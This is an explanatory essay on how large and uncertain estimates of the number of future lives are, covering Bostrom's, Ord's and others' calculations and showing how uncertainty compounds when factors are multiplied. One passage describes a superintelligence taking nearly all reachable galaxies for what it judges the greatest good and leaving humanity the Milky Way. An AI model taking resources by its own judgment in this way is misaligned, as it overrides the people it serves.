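# How uncertain estimates of the number of future lives are, and whether the uncertainty matters for decisions

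## What do the estimates count, and why does anyone make them?

Estimates of the number of future lives count the people, or beings that matter as people do, who might live from now on. The published figures start in the tens of billions, roughly the number of people who would be born in a few more centuries at the present rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a figure of 10^58, and some estimates are higher still. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) compares the future with an estimated 100 billion people who have lived so far. The astronomer Carl Sagan once expected another 500 trillion people over the next ten million years, a number that HuffPost's *The Astronomical Consequences Of An Existential Catastrophe* repeats. Most of the people who make such estimates today are philosophers who want to know how much weight the far future should carry in present decisions.

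Numbers this large are written as powers of ten. 10^3 is a thousand, 10^9 a billion and 10^12 a trillion. Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the number by ten and is called an order of magnitude. So 10^38 is 15 orders of magnitude larger than 10^23, or a million billion times as large, which is easy to miss because 38 is less than twice 23.

The estimates count lives in a broad sense. Newberry counts "human-life-equivalents" because some future beings might not be human. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use "human" for any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, including those of another species and those with no biology. A digital mind, which runs on a computer, counts as one life when it has a human lifetime's worth of experience. Nobody has shown that such minds are possible, but the highest figures all depend on them.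 This is because a computer might produce far more experience from a star's energy than farms and human bodies can.

### Bostrom's calculation of 2003

The best-known early estimate takes up less than a page. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked how many lives go unlived for every century that humanity puts off settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs. He multiplied and divided three round numbers:

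10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second per star ÷ 10^17 operations per second per brain = 10^38

The number of stars is a rough approximation. The computing power per star comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury about planet-sized computers that would run on a star's energy and be built with molecular nanotechnology that does not yet exist. Bostrom puts the brain's computing power at "roughly 10^17 operations per second or less", and a lower number would mean more lives. He adds almost nothing for simulating the minds' surroundings, because he thinks a convincing environment would take little computing power compared with the minds themselves.

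The division gives the number of minds that could run at the same time. If a lifetime lasts about a century, that makes 10^38 lives per century. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means around 10^29 fewer lives, by Bostrom's rounding. The 10^38 figure is the loss from one century of delay, so anyone who wants the total for the whole future has to multiply it by the number of centuries.

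Bostrom then offered a more cautious version for readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer. If an average star could support 10^10 biological humans, a little more than the Earth does today, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay would mean over ten trillion fewer lives.

On the same page, Bostrom cites a third figure, from the astronomer Milan Ćirković, in order to reject it. *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (Ćirković 2002) treats starlight that escapes into empty space as a lost opportunity for computation. The longer version of the paper, *Forecast for the Next Eon*, shows the calculation. A century of the supercluster's starlight corresponds to about 5 × 10^70 bits of information. Ćirković assumed that a civilisation could use a tenth of this, and divided by 10^23 bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate of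 the complexity of one human being. This gives about 5 × 10^46 lives per century, which Bostrom quotes as 10^46.

Ćirković calls this estimate an "absolute lower limit" about a page after calling any such estimate notoriously difficult and speculative. Bostrom objects that a lower bound should not assume that all the lost energy could do useful work, since no known technology comes close to achieving that. His wording is slightly unfair, given the factor of a tenth, but that factor lowers the estimate by only one order of magnitude, so the objection still holds.

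One page of one paper gives 10^46, 10^38 and 10^23 as answers to the same question, a range of 23 orders of magnitude. Bostrom was untroubled by this range, writing that what matters is "not the exact numbers but the fact that they are huge".

This seems right for his immediate purpose, which was to compare a second's delay with what ordinary philanthropy can achieve. Ten trillion lives clearly exceeds what philanthropy can achieve, as does 10^29. But the cautious version leaves out only digital minds and still assumes the settlement of all 10^13 stars. If ten billion people stay on one planet instead, the number of lives per century falls by another 13 orders of magnitude, to 10^10. Whether the uncertainty matters for decisions depends on whether some smaller number would change what anyone should do, and whether believable estimates go that low.

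### The argument that the figures serve

People estimate the number of future lives to support an argument about priorities. Bostrom first considers the loss from delay in colonizing space, then the loss from never colonizing it, which he thinks matters far more. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the risk of one. Writers often use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for both losses. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the EA Forum discussion site, suggests keeping "waste" for delay and using "astronomical stakes" for the danger of failure. Later authors have mostly used the estimates to show how much would be lost through failure.

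In its simplest form, the argument involves multiplying the number of lives at stake by how much some action would change the probability of survival, then comparing the result with the good that the same money or effort could do for people alive today.

Thorstad (2023) criticizes the argument in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, and sets out a version that Bostrom published in 2013. If Earth has a population of one billion for another billion years, that comes to 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then be worth a hundred million lives (10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8).

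Greaves and MacAskill run the same sum with 10^14 future lives, their figure for a humanity that never leaves the Earth and never creates digital minds. A reduction of 10^-8 is then worth a million lives. They compare this with insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. At that price, saving a million lives costs $4 billion. On this reckoning, if 10^14 is the right number, anyone who can buy a reduction of 10^-8 for less than $4 billion should prefer it to bednets. With their main estimate, 10^24, the same reduction is worth 10^16 lives, and saving that many at the bednet price would cost more than the world economy produces in 100,000 years. The cost of the reduction therefore hardly affects the choice at 10^24 lives, although it still does at 10^14.

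The million lives saved is an expected value, which is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) explains this with a lottery ticket that has a 1% chance of winning £300. Its expected value is £3, although no ticket ever pays £3. Similarly, the reduction of 10^-8 makes no difference to humanity's survival in 99,999,999 cases out of 100,000,000 and preserves 10^14 lives in the remaining case, which averages out to a million lives. Whether people ought to act on such averages when the probabilities are so small is a separate dispute.

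The argument also needs a reason why it would be good for those lives to exist. Total utilitarianism gives one. It holds that an outcome is better when it contains more total welfare, so adding good lives improves it. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, stresses that a new person's life is good in itself, apart from any pleasure it brings to parents or friends. On this view, if 10^38 happy lives never begin, the loss is on the scale of 10^38 lives. Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living. He considers this a modest assumption, since people commonly think present lives are worth living and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably arrange decent conditions.

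He also points out that his argument does not depend on utilitarianism. Someone who values friendship or noble character more than pleasure reaches the same conclusion, provided that each person's good counts in full however many others there are, and that a good does not lose value merely because it comes later. Greaves and colleagues defend the second condition with a choice between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture a hundred years from now. They think one should clearly save the two.

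A different step of the argument fails on person-affecting views. These views hold that outcomes matter only for people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create people is no loss. Extinction is still terrible on such a view, because it kills everyone alive. But the people who would have come later never exist to be deprived of anything, so extinction is equally bad whether there would have been 10^14 of them or 10^38.

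People who accept the multiplication tend to accept some form of longtermism. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe the mild form as the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. Their volume includes both supporters and critics of the idea. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. Greaves and MacAskill, who defend this stronger view, take "far" to mean more than about a century away. They first argue for it using expected values and total utilitarianism, then try to show that it holds without most of those assumptions.

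### Possible, expected and added lives

"The number of future lives" can mean three different quantities, and much confusion comes from swapping one for another. Possible lives are those that could exist if things went a certain way. Expected lives are the average number across all the ways things might go, including early extinction. Added lives are the difference an action makes to the expected number, and only these should be compared with the lives saved by bednets.

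An example from Greaves and colleagues contains all three. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, or ten million centuries. With ten billion people in each century, 10^17 lives are possible on this planet alone. Greaves and colleagues suppose that humanity has just a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, which makes the expected number at least 10^14, since this leaves out every future that ends sooner and any settlement of space. A $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids might halve the risk of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplying 10^14 by this reduction of one in two million gives 50 million added lives, at $400 each.

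| Quantity | How it arises in the asteroid example | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 10 million centuries × 10 billion people | 10^17 |
| Expected | 0.1% of the possible number | 10^14 |
| Added | expected number × 1 in 2 million | 5 × 10^7 |

Multiplying by the possible number instead would have made the same system seem to add 50 billion lives at 40 cents each. Both calculations make the system more cost-effective than bednets, which cost $4,000 a life. The mistaken one puts its advantage at a factor of ten thousand, and the correct one at a factor of ten, which a single doubtful assumption could wipe out.

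Bostrom's 10^38 is a number of possible lives. He calls it a lower bound on how many the supercluster could support if somebody settled it with the technology he describes, and it may well be one. The expected number of lives could be smaller, because it also depends on how likely settlement is. His claim that bringing colonisation forward by one second amounts to creating 10^29 lives is about added lives, and it assumes that colonisation will happen.

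The difference between expected and added lives is harder to see. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord illustrates it with a curve showing the value of humanity at each moment over time. The area under the curve is the value of the future. The value of an action is the area between that curve and the one humanity would follow after the action. An action can therefore add little value even if the future as a whole has a vast amount.

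Thorstad uses this point to criticize the calculation 10^16 × 10^-8, which he calls misleading, though not strictly false. The answer is a hundred million lives only if 10^-8 is a change in the chance that humanity survives all of the next ten million centuries. But people alive now can mostly affect the danger in their own century and perhaps a few after it.

A simple model in another of Thorstad's papers, *High risk, low reward*, shows how much this can matter. It assumes that the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, for ever, and that each century humanity survives is worth the same. Humanity could last indefinitely, but the expected value of its future is only four centuries' worth. With ten billion lives to a century, that is 40 billion expected lives. An action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds a tenth of a century's worth, or one billion lives.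 Even eliminating this century's risk would add only ten billion. A billion lives is still an enormous good, but cutting the risk by two percentage points would be a very large reduction to achieve, two million times the one in Bostrom's example. The model is harsh because it keeps the risk at 20% for ever. Many of those who fear extinction this century expect the risk to fall if humanity survives it, and in that case the same action can add far more lives.

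## Which factors are multiplied, and how well is each known?

The figure of 10^58 lives comes from a short passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Newberry found no serious earlier attempts to estimate the expected number of future lives, and named this passage as perhaps the closest thing to a precedent. Bostrom's 2003 paper covered only the Virgo Supercluster, while the book covers every star that spacecraft from Earth could ever reach. The book's two main totals are 10^35 lives if people remain biological and 10^58 if minds run on computers.

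### The two calculations in *Superintelligence*

Both estimates begin with self-replicating probes, machines that land near a star and build copies of themselves from local material. Because space is expanding, distant galaxies recede, and a slow probe would never reach the farthest ones. Bostrom estimates that probes could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars at 50% of the speed of light, and 2 × 10^20 at 99%.

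For biological people he supposes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could become so, and that each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years. If a life lasts a century, the sum is:

2 × 10^20 stars × 0.1 × 10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years per life = 2 × 10^35

Bostrom estimates 10^35 future lives, or 6 × 10^33 with the slower probes. He thinks even 10^35 is far too low, since people could take lifeless planets apart and build O'Neill cylinders, which are rotating space habitats with the inhabitants on the inside surface. That raises his total to perhaps 10^43. If the billion-year duration still applies, there would be about five quadrillion people around an average star at any one time. A star like the Sun gives off enough energy for that many people, at nearly 80 gigawatts each.

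The calculation for digital minds has more steps. A Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around a star, would gather about 10^26 watts from a star like the Sun. Bostrom assumes computers that turn this into 10^47 operations per second. Over 2 × 10^20 stars that comes to about 10^67 operations per second, and if a star shines for 10^18 seconds, the total is 10^85 operations. For one emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, he takes a typical estimate of 10^18 operations per second. An emulated lifetime of a century therefore needs some 10^27 operations, and:

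10^85 operations ÷ 10^27 operations per life = 10^58 lives

The arithmetic is correct, and without rounding the answer is 6 × 10^57. Two of Bostrom's inputs look wrong individually, but the errors roughly cancel. He uses 10^26 watts for a star's output, while the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. He uses 10^18 seconds for its lifetime, which is 32 billion years, about three times as long as the Sun will shine. Together, his figures imply 10^44 joules over a star's life. A formula in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) gives 1.2 × 10^44 joules for a star of the Sun's mass.

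Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an entry on a reference website, makes the same kind of calculation as Bostrom but gets a result about a million times lower. It starts from 4 × 10^20 stars, slightly more than Bostrom. It assumes that each star supports only 10^42 operations per second, the figure Bostrom used in 2003, and lasts only one billion years. Its lower requirement for a human-equivalent mind, 10^16 operations per second, partly offsets these lower figures. The result is 10^54 years of good life, or 10^52 lives of a century each. The entry gives 10^25 minds per star, but 10^42 divided by 10^16 is 10^26. It describes its method as "extreme handwaving".

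### How many stars are within reach?

Physics limits the number of stars we could ever reach. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light leaving the Earth today will never reach places beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and calls everything within it the affectable universe. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the limit at a redshift of about 1.8, which agrees with Ord's figure. Redshift measures how much the expansion of space has stretched a galaxy's light. Fewer than 5% of observable galaxies lie within the affectable universe.

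Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. The range for stars is wide because galaxies vary greatly in size and astronomers may have missed many small, faint ones. Better telescopes could narrow the range.

Spacecraft will be slower than light. If they travel at a constant fraction of light speed, they cover that fraction of the distance light would, and the volume they can reach is proportional to the cube of that fraction. At 10% of light speed, a civilisation can reach a thousandth of the galaxies it could reach at light speed.

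Bostrom's star counts match a different calculation, from *Eternity in six hours* by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. Their probes reach 116 million galaxies if launched at 50% of light speed, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%. With about 50 billion stars in each galaxy, the lowest and highest of these counts give Bostrom's 6 × 10^18 and 2 × 10^20 stars. Ord's cube rule gives 2.5 billion galaxies at 50% of light speed, more than twenty times Armstrong and Sandberg's figure. Most of the gap arises because their probes coast after a single launch and lose speed as space expands, while Ord's stop along the way and accelerate again, which doubles the distance they cover. Most of the rest is because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

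The energy needed for the launches is a minor obstacle by comparison. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a Dyson swarm around the Sun could collect enough energy in six hours to launch fusion probes to all 762 million galaxies, if each probe's self-replicating machinery weighed 30 grams. If it weighed 500 tonnes, collecting the energy would take 11,400 years, which is still short on a cosmic timescale.

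The date of departure also matters little. Ord calculates that about three of the 20 billion galaxies still within reach slip out of reach every year. A delay of a million years loses 0.02% of them, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in five billion. After about 150 billion years, however, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would still be within reach, because gravity holds them together.

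The estimates so far assume that probes leave the Milky Way, but probes slower than about 0.2% of light speed may not escape its gravity. A civilisation confined to the galaxy has roughly 10^11 stars, 12 orders of magnitude below the top of Ord's range. Whether anyone builds and sends faster probes depends on engineering and motives rather than cosmology.

The ceiling depends on the standard cosmological model, in which the dark energy that accelerates the universe's expansion has constant density. Ord notes some evidence against that model. If the expansion does not keep accelerating, there is no event horizon, and his limits would need recalculating.

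### How much energy, and for how long?

Bostrom counts only the energy that stars emit as light, which is a small part of the energy in their mass. A star radiates less than 0.1% of its mass as light over its life. Matter that falls into a black hole through the hot disc around it releases 5.7% of its mass as light, so a civilisation that fed its stars to black holes could get more than fifty times as much energy from them.

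The absolute limit is the energy in all matter. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation whose probes travel at 99% of light speed could reach 2.27 × 10^52 kilograms of matter, of which stars make up less than 1%. Converting all of it into energy would yield about 10^5 times as much as starlight provides. This limit is generous because, according to Ord, 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. Dark energy would far exceed all other sources, since the total grows as space expands, but Sandberg and colleagues think it is unusable in principle.

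There is no corresponding lower limit. Humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts, one part in 30 trillion of the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how automated factories could capture the Sun's output by dismantling Mercury to make solar collectors. Each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next, so the work would take only 31 years. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, but that loss is trivial compared with the uncertainty about whether anyone will build the collectors, and around how many stars.

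The number of biological lives grows in proportion to the time available, which Bostrom's figure takes to be a billion years. The smallest red dwarfs burn for trillions of years, and new stars will keep forming for somewhere between 1 and 100 trillion years, so people who moved from dying stars to young ones could last up to 100,000 times as long as his figure allows. The number of digital lives is limited by the stock of energy, and spreading the same energy over a longer period doesn't allow more operations unless each operation uses less energy.

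The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that no civilisation can last for ever in a universe with constant dark energy, though they doubt that a limit so far off is of practical interest. A civilisation could end much sooner for other reasons, and neither of Bostrom's calculations includes that possibility.

### How much computing does the energy buy?

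The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must give off a minimum amount of heat. That minimum, the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

Dividing the Sun's output by this minimum energy per erasure gives 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second, which matches Bostrom's figure of 10^47. He says his 10^58 estimate rests on "quite conservative assumptions about the efficiency of computronium", his term for matter arranged to compute as well as possible. In effect, he assumes a computer that works at room temperature and wastes almost nothing. This is conservative only in that computers might run colder or avoid erasing bits. The planet-sized computers behind the 2003 figure would get 10^42 operations per second from a star, 100,000 times fewer.

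The units also don't match. Landauer's limit applies to erasing a single bit, but estimates of the brain's computing power often count arithmetic operations on numbers many bits long, each of which erases many bits on ordinary hardware. Dividing 10^85 by 10^27 ignores this difference, so the 10^58 could be too high by a couple of orders of magnitude for this reason alone.

Reversible computing could more than make up for the difference. A reversible computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the machine to its original state without erasing anything. In principle, only setting up the input and writing the output must use energy. The Landauer limit therefore caps the number of erasures but not the number of operations. In practice, every machine makes errors, and correcting an error means erasing a bit. Sandberg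 and colleagues conclude that even the most advanced civilisation would have to use some energy to correct errors and would eventually run out.

### Would it pay to wait for a colder universe?

The minimum energy needed for an erasure is proportional to temperature, so the same amount of energy allows more erasures in a colder place. The coldest surroundings available almost everywhere are the cosmic background radiation, the afterglow of the Big Bang, which is now about 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). It cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have fallen below roughly 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, and a different, constant source of radiation will keep the surroundings from cooling further. Because that temperature is about 10^30 times lower than today's, Sandberg and colleagues infer that a civilisation could do up to 10^30 times as much computing by saving its energy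 until then.

The 10^30 figure comes from an attempt to explain why astronomers see no aliens. The idea is that advanced civilisations may have gathered their resources and gone dormant, as some animals do in hot summers (aestivation). If the figure is right, the mass of the Earth alone, turned into energy at the end of the wait, would power more computing than the observable universe could today. Including this factor in Bostrom's chain would multiply his 10^58 by more than all the other physical factors together.

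Sandberg and colleagues doubt that anyone could obtain the full amount. Near the lowest temperature, a computer loses heat so slowly that it would have to pause for 10^17 years for each bit it erased. Below about 10^-8 kelvin, further cooling also stops reducing errors, because quantum effects cause more of them than heat does. They call a civilisation that computes at 10^-8 kelvin "more realistic". It would gain a factor of about 3 × 10^8 over computing at today's background temperature. With the ordinary matter of one supercluster, it could perform 10^93 erasures, compared with 10^115 at the coldest limit.

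In their third case, the civilisation must finish computing before its protons decay in 10^33 years, so it has to run at a higher temperature. They give 10^80 erasures for this case, but the power and temperature they state imply about 10^90.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the aestivation argument misidentifies the scarce resource. A computer uses up negentropy when it erases a bit. Negentropy measures how far a system is from the even, disordered state in which nothing more can happen. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

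They illustrate this with two bodies at different temperatures. An engine that runs on the heat flowing from the hotter body to the cooler one can power the erasure, and the cooler body absorbs the disorder. No heat has to go into the background radiation, so its temperature makes no difference. This can continue until the two bodies reach the same temperature. The universe today is full of matter that has not yet reached a common temperature. A civilisation can use those differences now without giving up anything later, provided it puts the disorder into matter it controls and not into the background radiation. Waiting helps only once the civilisation controls all the matter within reach and has brought it to a single temperature.

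The reply by Bennett and colleagues removes the reason for going dormant now, but it has less effect on the estimated number of lives. In their model, there is still a gain from waiting at the very end, when the only resource left is the temperature difference between the exhausted matter and a cooling sky. This gain grows as the final temperature falls, so it could be huge, but they say it is unclear whether it would survive in a more realistic model of the universe. Ord treats the gain from waiting only as an upper bound, since reliable hardware may be impossible at such temperatures, and no stronger claim seems justified.

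If the gain is real, it also changes the value of reaching distant galaxies. Ord calculates that waiting 500 billion years in one galaxy might achieve as much as using a billion galaxies whose results must reach a central point before expansion separates the galaxies in about 150 billion years. Separate lives don't need to send results anywhere, so the number of lives would still grow in proportion to the number of galaxies.

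### How many operations does a mind need?

To simulate a human brain, Bostrom used 10^17 operations per second in 2003 and 10^18 in 2014, and Arbital uses 10^16. These figures are close together, but they share a method. Arbital's version, the simplest, multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 100 operations per second per connection. The entry questions whether so few operations could reproduce a connection faithfully. It also questions whether the brain uses its computing power at all efficiently, and if it doesn't, the true requirement would be lower.

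The spread is much wider if it includes different assumptions about how much detail a simulation needs. *Superintelligence* gives figures for this in an earlier chapter, and the blog post *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016) reproduces them. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. More detailed models take three or four orders of magnitude more than the realistic one, while models that treat groups of neurons as units take two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple one. For 100 billion neurons, the total ranges from 10^11 to 10^21 operations per second.

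This range reflects uncertainty about which level of detail matters, so faster computers would not narrow it. A simulation that behaves like a person might not have experiences, and only minds that have them should be counted. Physics does not set an upper limit on the range either, since a brain can always be simulated in more detail. If digital minds, unlike human ones, can pause, copy themselves or live for a million years, the total also depends on the convention used to divide their operations into human lifetimes.

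### What share of the resources would go to minds?

The calculation that leads to 10^58 has no factor for the share of stars used to power emulations. It therefore effectively assumes that the share is 100%, with every star powering emulations from the time it is settled until it burns out. This assumption has the least evidence behind it of any in the calculation.

Sandberg and colleagues argue that nearly any goal benefits from more resources. This is a reason to expect a civilisation to expand, but not to expect it to use those resources to support minds. It might spend its energy on knowledge or, in an example from Bennett and colleagues, on works of art the size of galaxies. Ord suggests that a civilisation that had hoped to bring life to a barren universe might turn to exploration and stewardship if it found simple life everywhere. He also points out that a civilisation's values could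 drift over billions of years until its original aims had disappeared.

Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom considers an uneven split, in which a superintelligence could devote almost all of the accessible universe to what it took to be the greatest moral good and leave humanity the Milky Way. He presents this as a good outcome, and it might be one for the people living in it. But with 4.13 billion galaxies in reach, human-like minds would have less than a billionth of the resources, and the estimate of 10^58 would fall to about 10^48. Nothing in physics prevents their share from being even smaller, or zero.

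### What if others are already there?

Bostrom states that his estimate of 10^58 future lives assumes an observable universe with no other civilisations. If others are expanding too, humanity's descendants would get only some of the stars within their range. Nobody has detected any, but they could exist undetected, because we see distant galaxies as they were billions of years ago, and a civilisation spreading at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after the first sign of it.

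Estimates of how common such civilisations are depend heavily on what we should conclude from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, and therefore a universe where civilisations are common. But we see no sign of other civilisations, which is evidence that they are not too common, since some would otherwise have reached us by now. In one calculation that combines both considerations and assumes a usual travel speed of 80% of light speed, others will on average have settled 95% of the reachable universe before anyone from Earth arrives. Without us, others would eventually have settled about 70% of the remaining 5%, and about 30% of it would have stayed empty.

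On this view humanity could have 5% of the reachable universe, and 30% of that share, or 1.5% of the whole, would go unused if humanity died out. Anyone who values the lives of aliens as much as those of our descendants should therefore divide the estimated loss from extinction by nearly seventy, while someone who values only our descendants should divide it by twenty.

Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model describes civilisations that expand fast and visibly change the regions they take. In one scenario from a later simulation built on this model, there are about 7,000 such civilisations in a volume the size of the observable universe, and one that started from Earth would control around 0.1% of the region that light from here could reach. In another scenario, there are only about 150, they expand at 85% of light speed, and ours would control 31% of that region. The result changes under a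 rival principle, the self-sampling assumption, under which we should reason as if we were a random member of some group of observers. One version of that principle leads to about 85% confidence that we would never meet any such civilisation, although this depends on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life.

Other civilisations might leave our descendants anywhere from all to a thousandth of what they could otherwise use. Even a thousandfold reduction is small compared with the range for operations per mind. The share left to our descendants is also the only factor here that depends on choices made by anyone other than humans and their machines.

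### The ranges side by side

The widths below are in orders of magnitude. They do not simply add up, because the factors are unlikely to all take their extreme values at once, and some apply only to biological people and others only to digital minds.

| Factor | Value in *Superintelligence* | Range | Width | Physics or choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars within reach of probes at half light speed or more | 2 × 10^20 | 6 × 10^18 to 10^23 | 4 | Physics, given the speed |
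| Stars settled, if probes might never leave the Milky Way | 2 × 10^20 | 10^11 to 10^23 | 12 | Choice, below a physical ceiling |
| Share left by other civilisations | All | 0.1% to all | 3 | An unknown fact about the universe, and the choices of others |
| Biological people per star, averaged over all stars | 10^8 | 10^8 to 5 × 10^15 | 8 | Choice |
| Years of biological habitation | 10^9 | 10^9 to 10^14, without early extinction | 5 | Choice, below a physical ceiling |
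| Energy obtained, compared with starlight | 1 | 1 to 10^5, if collectors surround every star | 5 | Physics; choice decides how much anyone collects |
| Operations per second from one star, without waiting | 10^47 | 10^42 to 10^49 | 7 | Physics, unless computing is reversible |
| Gain from waiting for a colder universe | 1 | 1 to 10^30 | 30, or 8 at 10^-8 kelvin | Disputed physics, and a choice to wait |
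| Operations per second for one mind | 10^18 | 10^11 to 10^21 | 10 | An unknown fact about minds |
| Share of resources spent on minds | All | None to all | No limit | Choice |

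## How much does the uncertainty grow when the factors are multiplied?

Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and dividing subtracts them. For example, 10^20 × 10^26 is 10^46 because 20 + 26 = 46. On a logarithmic scale, a product of uncertain factors is therefore a sum of uncertain numbers. If an estimate of the number of stars is wrong by two orders of magnitude, the exponent of the final answer is wrong by two, and an equal error in the computing power of a mind has the same effect.

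The simplest method, multiplying all the low ends together and then all the high ends, nearly always gives too wide a range for the product. If the factors are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others, some will probably turn out higher than expected and others lower, and the errors will partly cancel.

The standard deviation measures how far a quantity typically lies from its average, and its square is the variance. In a bell curve, about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the average, and 90% lies within 1.645. When independent factors are multiplied, the variances of their logarithms add, so the standard deviation of the product's logarithm is the square root of the sum of the squares of theirs. If nine independent factors are each typically wrong by a factor of two, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√9 = 2^3,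 or 8. It would be wrong by a factor of 2^9, or 512, if every factor were off by two in the same direction.

### An illustrative calculation

The example below is illustrative, not a published estimate. Its medians follow Bostrom's calculation for digital minds, except that minds get 1% of the resources instead of all of them. The standard deviations, in powers of ten, are rough judgements based on what is still uncertain in physics and computing.

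| Factor | Median | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars reached | 10^20 | 1 | 1 |
| Watts per star | 10^26 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Seconds of output | 10^18 | 2 | 4 |
| Operations per joule | 10^21 | 3 | 9 |
| Operations per life (divides) | 10^27 | 2 | 4 |
| Share of resources spent on minds | 10^-2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Lives** | **10^56** | **4.7** | **22.09** |

Each factor has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The product is therefore lognormal too, and its median is the product of the factors' medians, so the logarithm of its median is 20 + 26 + 18 + 21 − 27 − 2 = 56. We divide by the number of operations per life, but its uncertainty still adds to the variance of the logarithm, because an error in a divisor changes the result by as large a factor as the same error in a multiplier.

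The 90% range extends 1.645 × 4.7, or 7.7 orders of magnitude, on either side of the median. It runs from about 10^48 to 10^64, a width of about 15 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the 5th percentiles together and then the 95th percentiles would instead give a range from 10^39 to 10^73, a width of about 34.

The deviations are squared before they are added, so the largest ones dominate the total. If astronomers knew exactly how many stars are within reach, the combined deviation would fall only from 4.7 to 4.6. If physicists settled how many operations a joule can power, it would fall to 3.6, and the 90% range would shrink to 12 orders of magnitude.

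### Cautious inputs give an extreme answer

Risk analysts call the effect of choosing a cautious value for every factor "compounded conservatism". *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) considers a risk that is the product of several independent inputs. If an analyst uses the same high percentile of each input, the answer lies at a higher percentile of the risk. In the example above, multiplying six 95th percentiles gives 10^73, which is at about the 99.98th percentile of the product, so the chance that the true number is higher is only about 1 in 6,400.

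This has caused trouble in the clean-up of polluted sites in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency had decided that no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a cancer risk above its goal. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* argues that the methods and exposure figures prescribed in the agency's own guidance distorted that criterion.

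The same thing happens at the low end. In this example, a cautious estimate of future lives, with a 95% chance that the true number is higher, is 10^48, but multiplying six cautious inputs gives 10^39, about a billion times lower. Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 mixes cautious and optimistic inputs. He calls his assumptions about computing efficiency conservative, but he also assumes that minds use every star, so it is hard to say what percentile his estimate represents.

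### The mean is far above the median

The expected number of lives is the mean of the distribution, and the mean of a lognormal distribution can be far above its median. To see why, suppose a number is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1, but the mean is 5.05, because multiplying 1 by ten adds 9, while dividing it by ten subtracts only 0.9.

The general formula takes a few steps. Write the number of lives as 10^Y, where Y follows a bell curve with median m and standard deviation s. Since 10^Y is the same as e^(kY), with k = ln 10 ≈ 2.303, the mean is the average of e^(kY). To find it, multiply e^(ky) by the height of the bell curve at each value y, which is proportional to e^(−(y − m)²/2s²), and add up the results. Multiplying the two terms adds their exponents, and completing the square gives:

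ky − (y − m)²/2s² = km + k²s²/2 − (y − m − ks²)²/2s²

The last term describes another bell curve, of the same width but shifted upwards by ks². Its total area is still 1, so the mean is e^(km + k²s²/2). Dividing the exponent by k converts it back to powers of ten:

log10(mean) = m + (ln 10 / 2) × s²

In the example, the mean is about 10^81, which is 25.4 orders of magnitude above the median (1.151 × 22.09), or 5.4 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. The chance that the true number is higher than the mean is about 3 in 100 million.

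The shifted curve is centred at 56 + 50.9, or about 107, so half of the expected number of lives comes from outcomes with more than 10^107 lives. Those outcomes have a combined probability of about 1 in 10^27.

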